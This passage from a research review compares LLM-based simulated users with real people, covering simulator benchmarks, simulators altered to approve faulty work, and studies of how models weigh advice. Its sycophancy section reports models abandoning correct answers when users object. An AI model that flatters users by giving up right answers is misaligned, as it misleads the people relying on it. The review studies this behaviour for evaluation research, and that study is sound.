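Zhou, Sun and colleagues created the User-Sim Index, the unweighted average of six scores, to compare simulators on more than the agent's success. Four of the scores compare people and simulators on conversational style, how much information they give, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to errors. The fifth is based on calibration error, and the sixth compares the ratings that people and models give the same conversations.

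Each of the four conversation scores is itself an average of several measures, such as the share of messages that contain a polite word. For a measure with the value $M$ in the simulator and $H$ in people, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

For example, 15.3% of people's messages contained a polite word, compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's. This gives a score of about 48, where 100 would mean equal rates.

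The table shows the results for some of the simulators. The first row compares groups of people with one another.

| | Style | Information | Clarification | Reactions | Ratings | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 11.1 | 74.7 |
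| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 17.2 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 10.1 | 61.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 8.1 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of all 31 simulators, but it was still nearly 17 points below people. Newer models were not reliably better. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points lower than the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted the agent's success as well as a second group of people would have, but its index was among the lowest. A simulator can therefore give roughly the right success rates without talking like the people it represents.

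The largest differences were in style. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. In one task, a person gave the agent only a name and a postcode, while GPT-4o put the same details into full sentences and added that it didn't remember its order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns and the person took eight. Simulators also tended to give more details early, which makes the agent's work easier. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users used polite words in 39.2% of messages and asked questions in 18.8%, compared with 19.9% and 9.8% for people.

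Most of the questions a customer asks are requests for information, so asking more questions does not necessarily mean checking the agent's answers more. The index measures pushback separately by counting phrases such as "are you sure?". This is one of five measures in the clarification score and makes up only a thirtieth of the index. A simulator that never challenged the agent would lose about three points for it, so a high index is weak evidence that a simulator would question a wrong answer.

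### What happens after a mistake

Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that simulators push back less than people when a conversation goes wrong. In one example that supports this, a person in an airline task gave the agent a reservation number, saw from the reply that the flight was between the wrong cities, and told the agent so. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave a number that the agent said belonged to a different trip. It apologized and said it didn't know the right number, but still told the agent to add three bags to that reservation. This is careless but not quite overreliance, since the agent had correctly pointed out the problem.

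The statistics are less convincing. GPT-4o changed its approach or asked for an alternative in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people, and the researchers interpret this as politely working around errors. But a program identified these messages by words such as "instead", whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. In another of the paper's examples, a person opens by asking to exchange luggage for the same set "in red instead", which would presumably count. On a smaller set of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini changed its approach or asked for an alternative in 8% of messages, compared with 12% for people.

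The researchers also used those 50 tasks to test whether a better prompt would help. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, but its rate of emotional messages, which had matched people's at 1.3%, fell to 0.7%. Its index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

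Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and decided who had caused each failure.

| Who caused the failure | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| The user | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Something else | 8.9% | 2.2% |

People caused more of the failures than simulated users did, which the researchers attribute to ambiguity, misunderstandings and doing only part of what the task required. The user and the agent were both at fault in five failures with people and one with a simulated user. In some of these, the agent may have made a mistake that the user let pass, which would be overreliance, but the categories don't show whether this happened.

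*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls simulators' general tendency to cooperate too much "benevolence bias". Training that rewards agreeable replies may be one cause. To counter it, some researchers have built simulators of uncooperative users, who insist on their demands, manipulate the agent emotionally or have malicious aims. These users are harder to serve, but a rude customer can still accept a wrong refund amount. Making a simulator less pleasant doesn't necessarily make it better at noticing errors, or make it notice them about as often as people do.

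### Satisfaction with a failed task

Zhou, Sun and colleagues had people rate the agent after each conversation, and had language models rate the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the quality of the experience higher than people did. Its ratings were 1.11 points higher for how human the agent seemed, on a three-option question, and 0.83 points higher for whether it would use the agent again, on a five-option one. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. High ratings for the agent therefore do not reliably show whether a simulated user would accept a failed result.

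The survey also provides the closest thing to a measure of unchecked acceptance in either τ-bench study. When the automatic check found that the agent had failed, people still judged the task successful 70.6% of the time. If the check was right every time, most of the affected customers would have left believing their booking or order was correct.

The true rate is probably lower. Later audits found faults in the benchmark's tasks and scoring, and an agent can sometimes solve a problem in a way the check doesn't allow for. People also judged 33% of the conversations that passed the check to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. In some of these, the agent had probably been right to refuse a request, because 81% of the conversations in which people reported a policy-based refusal had passed.

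The participants also had little reason to look closely, because the orders weren't theirs and a mistake wouldn't leave them with the wrong parcel. But the researchers may have excluded some of the least careful people. They kept only conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the role well and answered the survey thoughtfully. In a trial on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 15, but one of the researchers would have kept six of those.

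Zhou, Sun and colleagues also don't report how often a simulator judged these failed conversations successful, so there is no simulated figure to compare with the 70.6%. GPT-5.1 was stricter than people about completion overall, so it might have approved fewer of them, although its generous ratings suggest the opposite. But it was rating conversations that other people had already finished, and it might be less strict about one in which it had played the customer and approved each step itself.

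### Simulators altered to approve faulty work

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately altered simulators to check whether existing tests would detect a simulated user that approves everything. Their agents produce apps, games, documents and images instead of changing bookings. The user has to look at the result and decide whether it is good enough, which is closer to judging advice than most τ-bench tasks are.

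For each real session, the researchers wrote a profile of the user's goal, requirements and style, and had GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model from 2026, play that user with a new agent. The simulator could see the text files the agent had produced and summaries of any tool errors. The researchers then repeated the session with one of ten alterations and compared the two versions' scores on three existing evaluation suites. The table counts an alteration as detected by a suite if the altered session scored reliably lower on at least one of the suite's measures.

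| The altered user | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favors one agent | missed | missed | missed |
| Stays dissatisfied whatever the agent does | detected | detected | detected |
| Approves faulty work | detected | missed | missed |
| Stops too early | missed | missed | detected |
| States every requirement at the start | detected | detected | detected |
| Pursues a different goal | missed | detected | missed |
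| Forgets firm requirements | missed | missed | detected |
| Writes in a different style | detected | missed | detected |
| Helps the agent find and fix bugs | detected | detected | detected |
| Switches language | detected | detected | missed |

In the first alteration, the simulated user had instructions to excuse one agent's errors and accept imperfect work from it. If a simulator did this without being told to, a developer comparing two assistants could pick the wrong one. None of the three suites detected the alteration. A lenient user can still write naturally and pursue the right goal, so the problem may appear only when someone compares how the user treats different agents.

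The third alteration is the closest to overreliance. The simulated user was instructed to approve work with errors or missing requirements and move on to the next request. SimulatorArena detected this only through a rating of the user's writing, which has little to do with the approval itself. Across the three suites, the unaltered user had the higher combined score in only 29% to 37% of pairs, with ties counted as half. One reason the altered users did better is that SWE-Together counts fewer corrections and less frustration as better, so a user who never complains scores well.

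The User-Sim Index would not have done much to detect simulated users who approve faulty work either. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also tested its behavioral part on groups of simulated users. Even when every user in the altered group approved faulty work, the index had only a 55% chance of scoring an unaltered group higher, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The researchers propose a new suite with three levels. The first uses simulated users' reactions to rank agents, and checks the order against a reference ranking. An agent gains a point when a user accepts its work or ends the session, and loses one when a user corrects or rejects its work. The second level compares simulated and real users as groups, including the kinds of messages they send and how they react to errors. The third checks whether each simulated user kept to the goal, requirements, style and standards of the person it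 represents.

This suite detected all ten alterations, although the same team designed both the alterations and the suite. The researchers also used it to compare six unaltered simulators, and none was best at all three levels. SimulatorArena's simulator ranked agents most accurately, a profile-based simulator running on Claude Sonnet 5 did best at the second level, and one running on GPT-5.6 Terra did best at the third.

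At the second level, the measure based on kinds of messages always detected when every user in a group approved faulty work. When only half did, none of the second-level measures distinguished the altered groups from the unaltered ones. A group in which some users accept everything and others are careful could therefore go undetected, and people may well vary in this way.

Unaltered Terra may also have been more critical than real users, so adding some uncritical simulated users would bring the group's average closer to the human average. Two other results fit this explanation. Making Terra lenient towards one agent improved its score on the same measure in 87% of comparisons, and making it permanently dissatisfied lowered the score in 99%. If Terra was too critical, it erred in the opposite direction from the overly cooperative customers in τ-bench, but in the same direction as GPT-6 Luna,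 which Huang found objected to mistakes more than people did.

One of the second-level measures seems designed for exactly this problem. It calculates how much more often users react negatively after an agent's error:

$$\Delta = P(\text{negative} \mid \text{error}) - P(\text{negative} \mid \text{no error})$$

The score is then $100\,(1 - |\Delta_{\text{simulated}} - \Delta_{\text{real}}|/2)$. In a hypothetical case where real users react negatively 50% of the time after an error and 40% of the time otherwise, their $\Delta$ is 0.1. A simulated user that approves everything has a $\Delta$ of 0 and still scores 95. In the experiment, groups that approved faulty work scored higher on this measure than unaltered groups in 88% of comparisons. This measure also counts only technical errors, such as a program crashing, so it would miss an app that runs but lacks a feature the user asked for.

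The third level contains a more direct measure of unchecked acceptance. An AI judge counts how often the simulated user follows or violates the standards that the original user applied. If the original user insisted on image files and the simulated user approves a description of an image, that should count as a violation. But the measure combines approving too much with rejecting too much, so it isn't a rate of accepting faulty work. It scored the unaltered user higher than the one that approved faulty work in 61% of pairs, again counting ties as half. Human raters who tried to identify the altered version of a conversation did about as well, at 66%.

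Even unaltered simulators sometimes approved work that they shouldn't have. One simulated user wanted a name, logo, banner and description for a video channel. One agent produced the logo and banner as image files, while another produced only text to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect". Zhou, Hsu and colleagues do not report how often simulators made this mistake, or how often real users approved equally incomplete work.

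## Experiments that give language models advice to accept, reject or check

When a simulated customer approves an unfinished logo, the conversation rarely shows whether the model missed the problem or was too agreeable to mention it. Simpler experiments can help. In these, researchers give a language model advice and record what it does with it. They usually ask the model to do as well as it can, not to imitate a person, so the results show the tendencies a simulated user starts with, which a prompt to act like a person might change.

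### Weighing human and machine predictions

Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, adapted a dataset from an earlier study of how people rely on AI advice. In each round they gave ChatGPT-4 two predictions, each labelled as coming from a human, a machine-learning model or an unidentified source, along with each source's error in the previous round. They told it to take past performance into account. It then made a final prediction and rated its trust in both sources. They describe ChatGPT-4 as an agent that combines predictions, not as a stand-in for a person.

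The usual weight of advice measures how far someone moves from a first estimate, but here the model made no first estimate. Feng and colleagues instead measured how close the final prediction $F$ came to the human prediction $H$ and the machine prediction $M$:

$$\text{weight of human} = \frac{|M - F|}{|H - F| + |M - F|}$$

If the human predicts 40, the machine predicts 60 and the model answers 55, the human's prediction gets a weight of 5/20, or 25%, and the machine's gets 75%.

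When both sources had made similarly large errors, labeling a source "human" lowered its weight by 1.5 percentage points compared with leaving it unlabeled. The machine label made no clear difference. The human label's effect is small, since individual weights typically differed from the regression's predictions by about 20 points. It may be somewhat larger when a human source is paired with a machine source. The two weights in a round always add up to 100%, so rounds with two human sources average 50% whatever the model prefers, and including them makes the estimated effect smaller.

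Feng and colleagues also conclude that the model punished human errors more severely than machine errors, but their regression doesn't support this. For each extra unit of error in the previous round, a human source lost 0.29 points of weight and a machine source lost 0.30.

When errors were large, the model gave human sources less weight than unidentified ones, even though it rated its trust in both about equally.

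### Betting on the better adviser

*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* reports a much stronger preference for machines. In mid-2024, Bo, Mok and Anderson tested eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Each model was the decision-maker and had no persona.

In the first experiment, the models rated, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or recommending music. Every model trusted the expert more on average, by 5 to 31 points. In the survey that this experiment copied, people trusted experts more in 77% of the tasks. The models' preference for experts tended to be strongest on the same tasks as people's.

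The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the correct outcomes, and had them bet $100 on one of the two. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The models often bet on the algorithm even when the expert had the better record. People in the original betting experiment showed the opposite bias, avoiding an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. A designer who tested these models only with a questionnaire would have concluded that they shared people's distrust of algorithms.

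The preference was specific to the human and machine labels. When both predictors were algorithms, called A and B, the models showed no consistent preference between them.

Bo, Mok and Anderson repeated both experiments in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows how often a model bet on the better predictor, calculated for an average task from the published regressions. "Smaller" and "larger" refer to the two models tested from each family.

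| Models | Expert was better | Algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, smaller | 31% | 78% |
| 2024, larger | 68% | 97% |
| 2026, smaller | 93% | 98% |
| 2026, larger | 96% | over 99% |

The newer models nearly always chose the better predictor. They may still have slightly favored algorithms in their bets, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.06). Their trust ratings had also changed, and the average gap between expert and algorithm was now close to zero. GPT-5, the only model with a significant gap, rated the algorithm higher.

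Neither the older nor the newer models bet as people did. The older models favored algorithms where people tend to avoid them, and the newer ones mostly bet according to the track record. The researchers suggest that newer models, which are better at mathematics, may be less suitable for simulating people. A simulator's behavior may also change when its developer replaces the underlying model, so a 2024 comparison with people provides little evidence about a simulator built in 2026.

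### Paying for a check

The models in these experiments could not check anything, but Chu and Huang let models pay to find out more about a partner before relying on it. Their 324 scenarios cover situations such as resolving conflicting advice, reviewing a plan and handing over a job. Each scenario involves three consecutive decisions, and the prompt gives the partner's chances of success and the price of every action. They told the models to minimize the expected total cost rather than imitate people.

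Because the prompt contains all the relevant numbers, a program can work out the best decision at each stage. In one scenario, a partner is good at a type of job with probability 0.7. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time, and a weak one 30%. If the partner succeeds at the first job, the probability that it is good rises to

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.3} = 0.875$$

A software change then has a 40% chance of resetting the partner to an even chance of being good or weak, which lowers the probability that it is good to 0.725. The partner would then succeed at the final job 73.5% of the time. A failure would cost 12, so relying on the partner has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18. Guaranteed completion costs 3.50, so the model should rely on the partner. If the partner had failed at the first job, relying on it again would have an expected cost of 5.88, and the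 model should pay for the guarantee.

In 74 of the scenarios, the model had to decide at the start whether to pay for a test of one of two partners. A test was worth its price in 42 of them.

| Model | Best choice at all three stages (324 scenarios) | Unneeded tests bought (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 |
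| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 |

DeepSeek and Qwen score low in the first column partly because some of their answers were unreadable, which ended the scenario and counted as an error.

One of the unneeded tests cost 0.30, and every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought it. The expected total cost was 10.009 without the test and 10.262 with it. Excluding the fee, the total with the test was 9.962, so the information saved about 0.046, allowing for rounding. The fee was more than six times that saving.

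Across the seven models, 61 of the 108 unneeded tests could not have reduced later costs even if they had been free, because the model's best next step would have been just as good without the result. Claude Sonnet 5 would look careful if judged by how often it checks, but 29 of the tests it bought cost more than they were worth.

Chu and Huang tested no people and never asked a model to imitate one, so their results don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol would be a poor simulated user. People make many mistakes about when to rely on AI, but a model that can work out the best decision might also be able to work out the mistake a typical person would make, and make it when asked. The scenarios also state all the probabilities and prices, which real users almost never know.

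Whether a model can set its own ability aside depends partly on why simulated users differ from people. There are four likely reasons. A simulated user may already know the answer, may have learned during training to agree, may be able to check advice without effort, or may be based on too rational a picture of people. Learning to agree would make it accept more wrong advice than people do, while the other three would usually make it accept less.

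### Knowing the answer already

The clearest evidence that a model's knowledge interferes with simulating people comes from simulated schoolchildren. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) prompted six models to answer reading questions as a fifth-grader would. Real students answered 68.7% of the questions correctly, while the models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. Random guessing would have scored 37.8%. Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the newest models tested, had the highest score, so greater ability did not help it imitate a child.

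Despite instructions to imitate someone who knows less, these models got almost everything right. Like the ChatBench simulator, they would gain little from advice.

*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model cannot "unknow" how to solve a problem, so it still reasons by the expert's method when it plays a beginner. The problem can also appear later in a conversation. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls it "competence leakage" when a simulated learner shows knowledge or reasoning that its assigned profile lacks. Leakage is easy to overlook because what the learner says may be correct.

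According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), models that have not yet been trained as assistants reproduce many typical human false beliefs and faulty methods, although usually less often than people do. For overreliance, how often a simulator makes mistakes matters as much as which ones it makes, because a simulator that makes every common mistake, but each one too rarely, will still reject too much wrong advice.

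A model's knowledge affects how it uses advice through its confidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model answered a question, received advice from another model and answered again. When the advice opposed its first answer and that answer was hidden from it, it changed its answer up to 85% of the time. The model was very sensitive to opposing advice when its confidence was below a threshold, but mostly kept its answer when its confidence was higher. Jones and colleagues' students also gave in less when they were sure of their answers, but a simulator may be above its threshold on nearly every question.

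Knowledge doesn't explain every difference between simulators and people, though. The Rel-A.I. trivia game hid the agent's answer, so the simulators couldn't compare it with their own, but their reliance still differed widely from people's.

### Training that rewards agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what a user says even when it is wrong. Developers train chat models partly on human ratings of their answers, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier research that traces part of models' sycophancy to these ratings. Researchers often measure sycophancy by objecting to a model's answer and recording whether the model changes it. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when asked only "are you sure?"

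*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) separates objections to right answers from objections to wrong ones. It tested a Qwen model and a Llama model, neither of which was told to imitate a person. Objections to right answers led the models to switch to a wrong answer 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, while objections to wrong answers led them to the right one only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. The objections clearly did more harm than good, although part of this gap is to be expected because a model that abandons a wrong answer may pick another wrong one.

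These rates are fairly close to the 57% of cases in which students in Jones and colleagues' study gave up a right answer in their first conversation. The similarity could mislead a designer, because the students heard a chatbot argue for the wrong answer as persuasively as it could, while the models read a short objection. A simulator might therefore match people's average overreliance but not respond as they do when the advice becomes more or less convincing.

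An emotional objection also changed more of Llama's answers than a plain one did, but fewer of Qwen's. *Not One Belief* found that challenges offering no alternative answer made models abandon right answers but did not help them correct wrong ones.

Models vary so much in how often they give in to objections that nobody can assume a simulator will be too agreeable. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three small models with objections that gave no reasons. Gemma 2 gave in on 0.8% of the questions, Mistral on 10.7% and Llama 3.1 on 38.6%.

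Larger models also differ in ways that a single rate can hide. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed objections to eleven frontier models about 760,000 times and compared each replay with one that had the objection deleted. One model worked the problem out again and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without any written work. The models most affected by objections that stated the opposite answer were generally not the ones most affected by objections that only expressed doubt. A model that rarely gives in to "are you sure?" could therefore still follow an assistant that confidently states a wrong answer.

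Huang and Zhang also found that objections had several times more effect on questions where a model was close to undecided. But questions on which a model was certain still made up about half of the most affected cases. Knowing the answer therefore reduces a model's tendency to agree but doesn't eliminate it.

Training a model to resist objections may create a different mismatch with human behavior. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes between abandoning a right answer when the user offers no new information and correcting a wrong answer after receiving evidence. As its title states, training a model not to do the first can make it worse at the second. A simulated user built on such a model might accept less wrong advice but also ignore right advice that would have persuaded a person.

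In all of these tests, the model plays an assistant facing an objection, whereas a simulated user responds to an assistant's advice. The same tendency could carry over, because in both roles the model replies to a message that disagrees with it, but these experiments did not test whether it does. Huang's simulated users objected to an assistant's mistakes more often than real users did, which is some reason to doubt that the tendency carries over.

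### Checking that takes no effort or time

To look something up, a person has to open another page, read it and perhaps lose track of the task, whereas a simulated user in the same experiment only has to write that it would look the answer up. If effort is what usually stops people from checking, simulated users should check more often than people do.

No experiment appears to have directly tested whether language models give too little weight to the cost of checking advice. In Chu and Huang's scenarios, the fees were only numbers in a prompt, and the models did not have to spend more time or do more work when they bought a test. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash bought far too many tests, which is consistent with the idea. But GPT-5.6 Sol handled the same fees almost perfectly, and Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped eight useful tests while buying 21 it didn't need.

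Another of their comparisons suggests that some models favor actions that are presented as checks. It used seven pairs of scenarios in which the best choice was to learn about a partner. In one scenario of each pair, the model could do this by paying for an audit, and in the other by dividing the work so that the partner's own result would be visible. Claude Sonnet 5 bought the audit all seven times but never chose the informative way of dividing the work, always taking the option that was cheapest at that moment instead. A general willingness to pay for information therefore doesn't explain why it bought the audits.

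Fees also affect people differently from effort. A bored person may skip a check they know is worthwhile, or skip a worthless one and so make the best choice without any calculation. Bo and colleagues' participants, for example, often didn't finish a calculation that would have revealed what the AI recommended. A simulator that responds correctly to a fee of 0.30 might not reproduce either behavior.

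People are sometimes better than models at deciding what to find out. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) compared 46 people with several models in a game about gathering information. An ideal player would have gathered enough information to be right 68% of the time. The information people gathered would have let them be right about 1.5 percentage points less often. For GPT-5 mini, Grok 3 mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, all without extended reasoning, the shortfall was 6 to 8 points. A simulator that gathers information badly may check advice at the wrong moments, even if it checks about as often as people do.

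### Predicting that people are rational

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely language models match human decisions, using nearly 10,000 choices between gambles. A typical problem offers $5 for certain or some chance of winning more. In this research, the rational choice is the gamble with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. The researchers asked models from 2024 to predict what people would choose and, in a separate task, to simulate the participants by making the choices.

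People's choices correlated at 0.48 with the rational rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated at 0.94 with the rule, and its simulated choices at 0.90. Its predictions correlated only moderately with people's actual choices (0.61). Giving GPT-4o demographic profiles made no important difference, so the lack of a persona does not explain the result.

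Turning off step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o's predictions much less rational, but it also lowered their correlation with people's choices to 0.48. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices. These predictions were less rational than its predictions for people, and closer to people's actual choices.

People also assume that others are more rational than they really are. In a separate task, the researchers asked models to infer someone's preferences from that person's choices. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, because both assumed the choices were rational. A simulated user can therefore seem realistic to a designer who reads its conversations, even if its decisions are more rational than those of real users.

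Simulated participants in business experiments showed a milder version of the same problem. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that models made better decisions than people when ordering stock or forecasting. One experiment measured how far a forecast moved in response to the latest result, on a scale where the ideal in a stable market was 0 and people scored 0.59. The models also overreacted, but less than people did, which resembles how several simulators responded to hedged wording in the trivia game.

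Later research on gambles suggests that some newer models behave even more rationally, although it measured the models' own choices, not their predictions about people. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same problems to 20 models and 360 people. The choices of leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with the rule of maximizing expected payoff, compared with 0.14 for people. The human figure is low partly because the researchers chose problems on which people tend to depart from it.

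Ordinary conversational models were less rational than reasoning models, but their choices were not much closer to people's. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with people, at 0.42. The order of the options, and whether the problem described gains or losses, influenced conversational models more than people. Ge and colleagues compared versions of the same open models and traced the difference between conversational and reasoning models mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. A designer who avoids reasoning models to get a less rational simulator may therefore get one that makes mistakes people don't make.

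None of these experiments involved advice from an AI, so applying their results to overreliance requires a further inference. A model that predicts people will weigh the odds sensibly might also predict that they will doubt a confident chatbot. Its simulated users would then reject more wrong advice than real people do.

Newer models are still irrational in some kinds of decision. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models to choose between a standard and a premium version of a product, without telling them to imitate people. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when a sentence of context presented the purchase as something like a treat than when it presented it as routine or practical. Such cues move people in the same direction. Using larger models or step-by-step reasoning did not reliably remove the effect.

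However, the models did not seem to reach these choices the way people do. When a purchase is presented as a treat, people care less about price and more about quality. Among the ten models for which Sun and colleagues could measure this, both shifts appeared in only 26% of model-cue combinations. A simulator might therefore respond to one interface change much as people do, but quite differently when the price also changes.

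## Methods for making simulated reliance match human reliance

Language models weigh advice differently from people, so a researcher who wants human-like reliance has to change the simulator or correct its results. The simplest way is to tell the simulator how much to trust the assistant. Researchers also train models on records of human behavior, ask experts whether simulated conversations look real, or adjust simulated results with data from a small group of people. No published study appears to have tested any of these methods by comparing how much wrong advice real and simulated users accept.

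### Instructions and settings

A prompt can tell the simulator to trust or doubt the assistant, but a word like "skeptical" doesn't correspond to any particular acceptance rate. Prompting can also improve one measure while worsening another. In the trivia game, personas nearly halved the error in Phi 3.5's acceptance rate but made its differences between subjects less like those of humans. A researcher could keep rewriting the prompt until the simulator matched a known human rate, but only a new condition could then test whether it behaves like people.

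A program, instead of the model, can decide when the simulated user accepts wrong advice. If the researcher sets the acceptance rate at 60%, the program randomly selects six of every ten pieces of wrong advice to be accepted, and the model only writes the messages. The simulated rate then matches the chosen rate exactly, but the simulator can't be used to predict the effect of a warning, because the rate changes only when the researcher changes the setting.

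In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people adjusted to an assistant's record only when they learned the correct answers. A rate that stays fixed throughout a conversation would therefore be badly wrong for users who get this feedback, but may be roughly right for those who don't. The researchers suggest that much everyday use of AI may lack such feedback.

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides detailed controls for how simulated users participate in its 397 tasks, which cover customer service, coding, research and bargaining. One setting is the level of human agency, which runs from A1, where the AI agent works alone, through A3, an equal partnership, to A5, where the person leads and the agent helps on request. Another determines whether the user can answer the agent's questions, comment on its work, or approve and veto its actions. A third sets how patient, cooperative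 and assertive the user's persona is.

In one task, a customer wants to move a booking to the cheapest economy flights on the following day. At A1, the agent asked no questions and left the customer in business class. At A3, it asked about the cabin, got the user's approval and booked economy.

These settings control when and how the user can step in, but not how often the user accepts a wrong proposal. The nearest equivalent is risk tolerance, a trait that affects how the simulated user responds to requests for approval, but it is described in a prompt rather than set as a rate. The benchmark's safety score also can't detect overreliance, because it counts a sensitive action as safe if the user approved it beforehand. With a simulated user who approved everything, the safety score could be perfect, although some of the bad approvals would presumably lower the agent's success rate.

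The settings also leave much of the simulated user's behavior to the underlying model. On a sample of 60 tasks, a GPT-4.1 agent working alone succeeded 15.0% of the time. In an equal partnership with a simulated user, it succeeded 26.7% of the time when GPT-4.1 played the user and 40.0% when DeepSeek-V3 did. Four reviewers checked whether the scenarios were realistic. Wu and colleagues treat whether the simulated users behave like people as a separate question, which their human study did not test.

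### Training on chat logs

A model can also learn to simulate users from records of real conversations. The usual source is WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that people had with ChatGPT and agreed to share. The model learns to predict each user message from the conversation before it.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes two such models, UserLM-1b and UserLM-8b. The researchers had GPT-4o summarize what the user wanted in each of 384,336 conversations, so that they could later give the trained models a goal. They kept each person's conversations either all in the training data or all out of it, so that they could test the models on people the models hadn't seen. Logs also need cleaning. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), for example, describes removing formulaic requests that users had repeatedly copied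 and pasted.

Training on logs doesn't guarantee a match even on simple measures. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) compares the length of real and simulated conversations:

| User | Turns per conversation | Words per turn |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 113 |
| Model trained on logs | 3.6 | 86 |
| Prompted with a persona and goal | 7.9 | 75 |
| Prompted with a scenario | 8.6 | 68 |
| Prompted with a scenario and a length constraint | 4.5 | 92 |

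Of these simulators, the one with a length constraint came closest to people on both measures. Controlling a quantity directly makes it easy to match, and the match is little evidence that the simulator behaves like people in other ways.

The main problem with training a model on chat logs to simulate overreliance is that the logs show what users wrote but not what they decided. Suppose two people ask how much of a medicine to take and get the same wrong answer. One believes it, the other notices the mistake, and both close the window. Their logs are identical, so a model trained on them can't learn the difference.

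Users sometimes object in writing. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) labels 14.15% of users' reactions in WildChat as criticism, 1.26% as praise and the rest as neutral. The study trained versions of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, on such conversations and held out 4,000 to test how the models gave feedback. This could make a simulator object about as often as people do. But people may criticize an answer that is right or that they just dislike, and the neutral reactions presumably include many from people who had accepted a mistake. To measure overreliance, someone would have to find the wrong answers in the logs and work out which ones users believed.

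The logs are also getting old. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), the million conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024. Their users were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and may have learned to expect mistakes that newer assistants rarely make. A simulator trained on their reactions could rely too little on a current assistant, or too much on one whose mistakes are harder to notice.

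Training data that include people's decisions are more useful. The ChatBench simulator was trained on users' final answers as well as their messages, and its predictions of their accuracy improved considerably. Chang and colleagues did not report whether its acceptance of wrong advice also became more like people's.

### Training on psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Its training data cover 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. The researchers wrote out each experiment as text, including the instructions, what the participant saw and what they chose. They then added parameters equal to 0.15% of the original model and trained them to predict only the choices, not the rest of the text.

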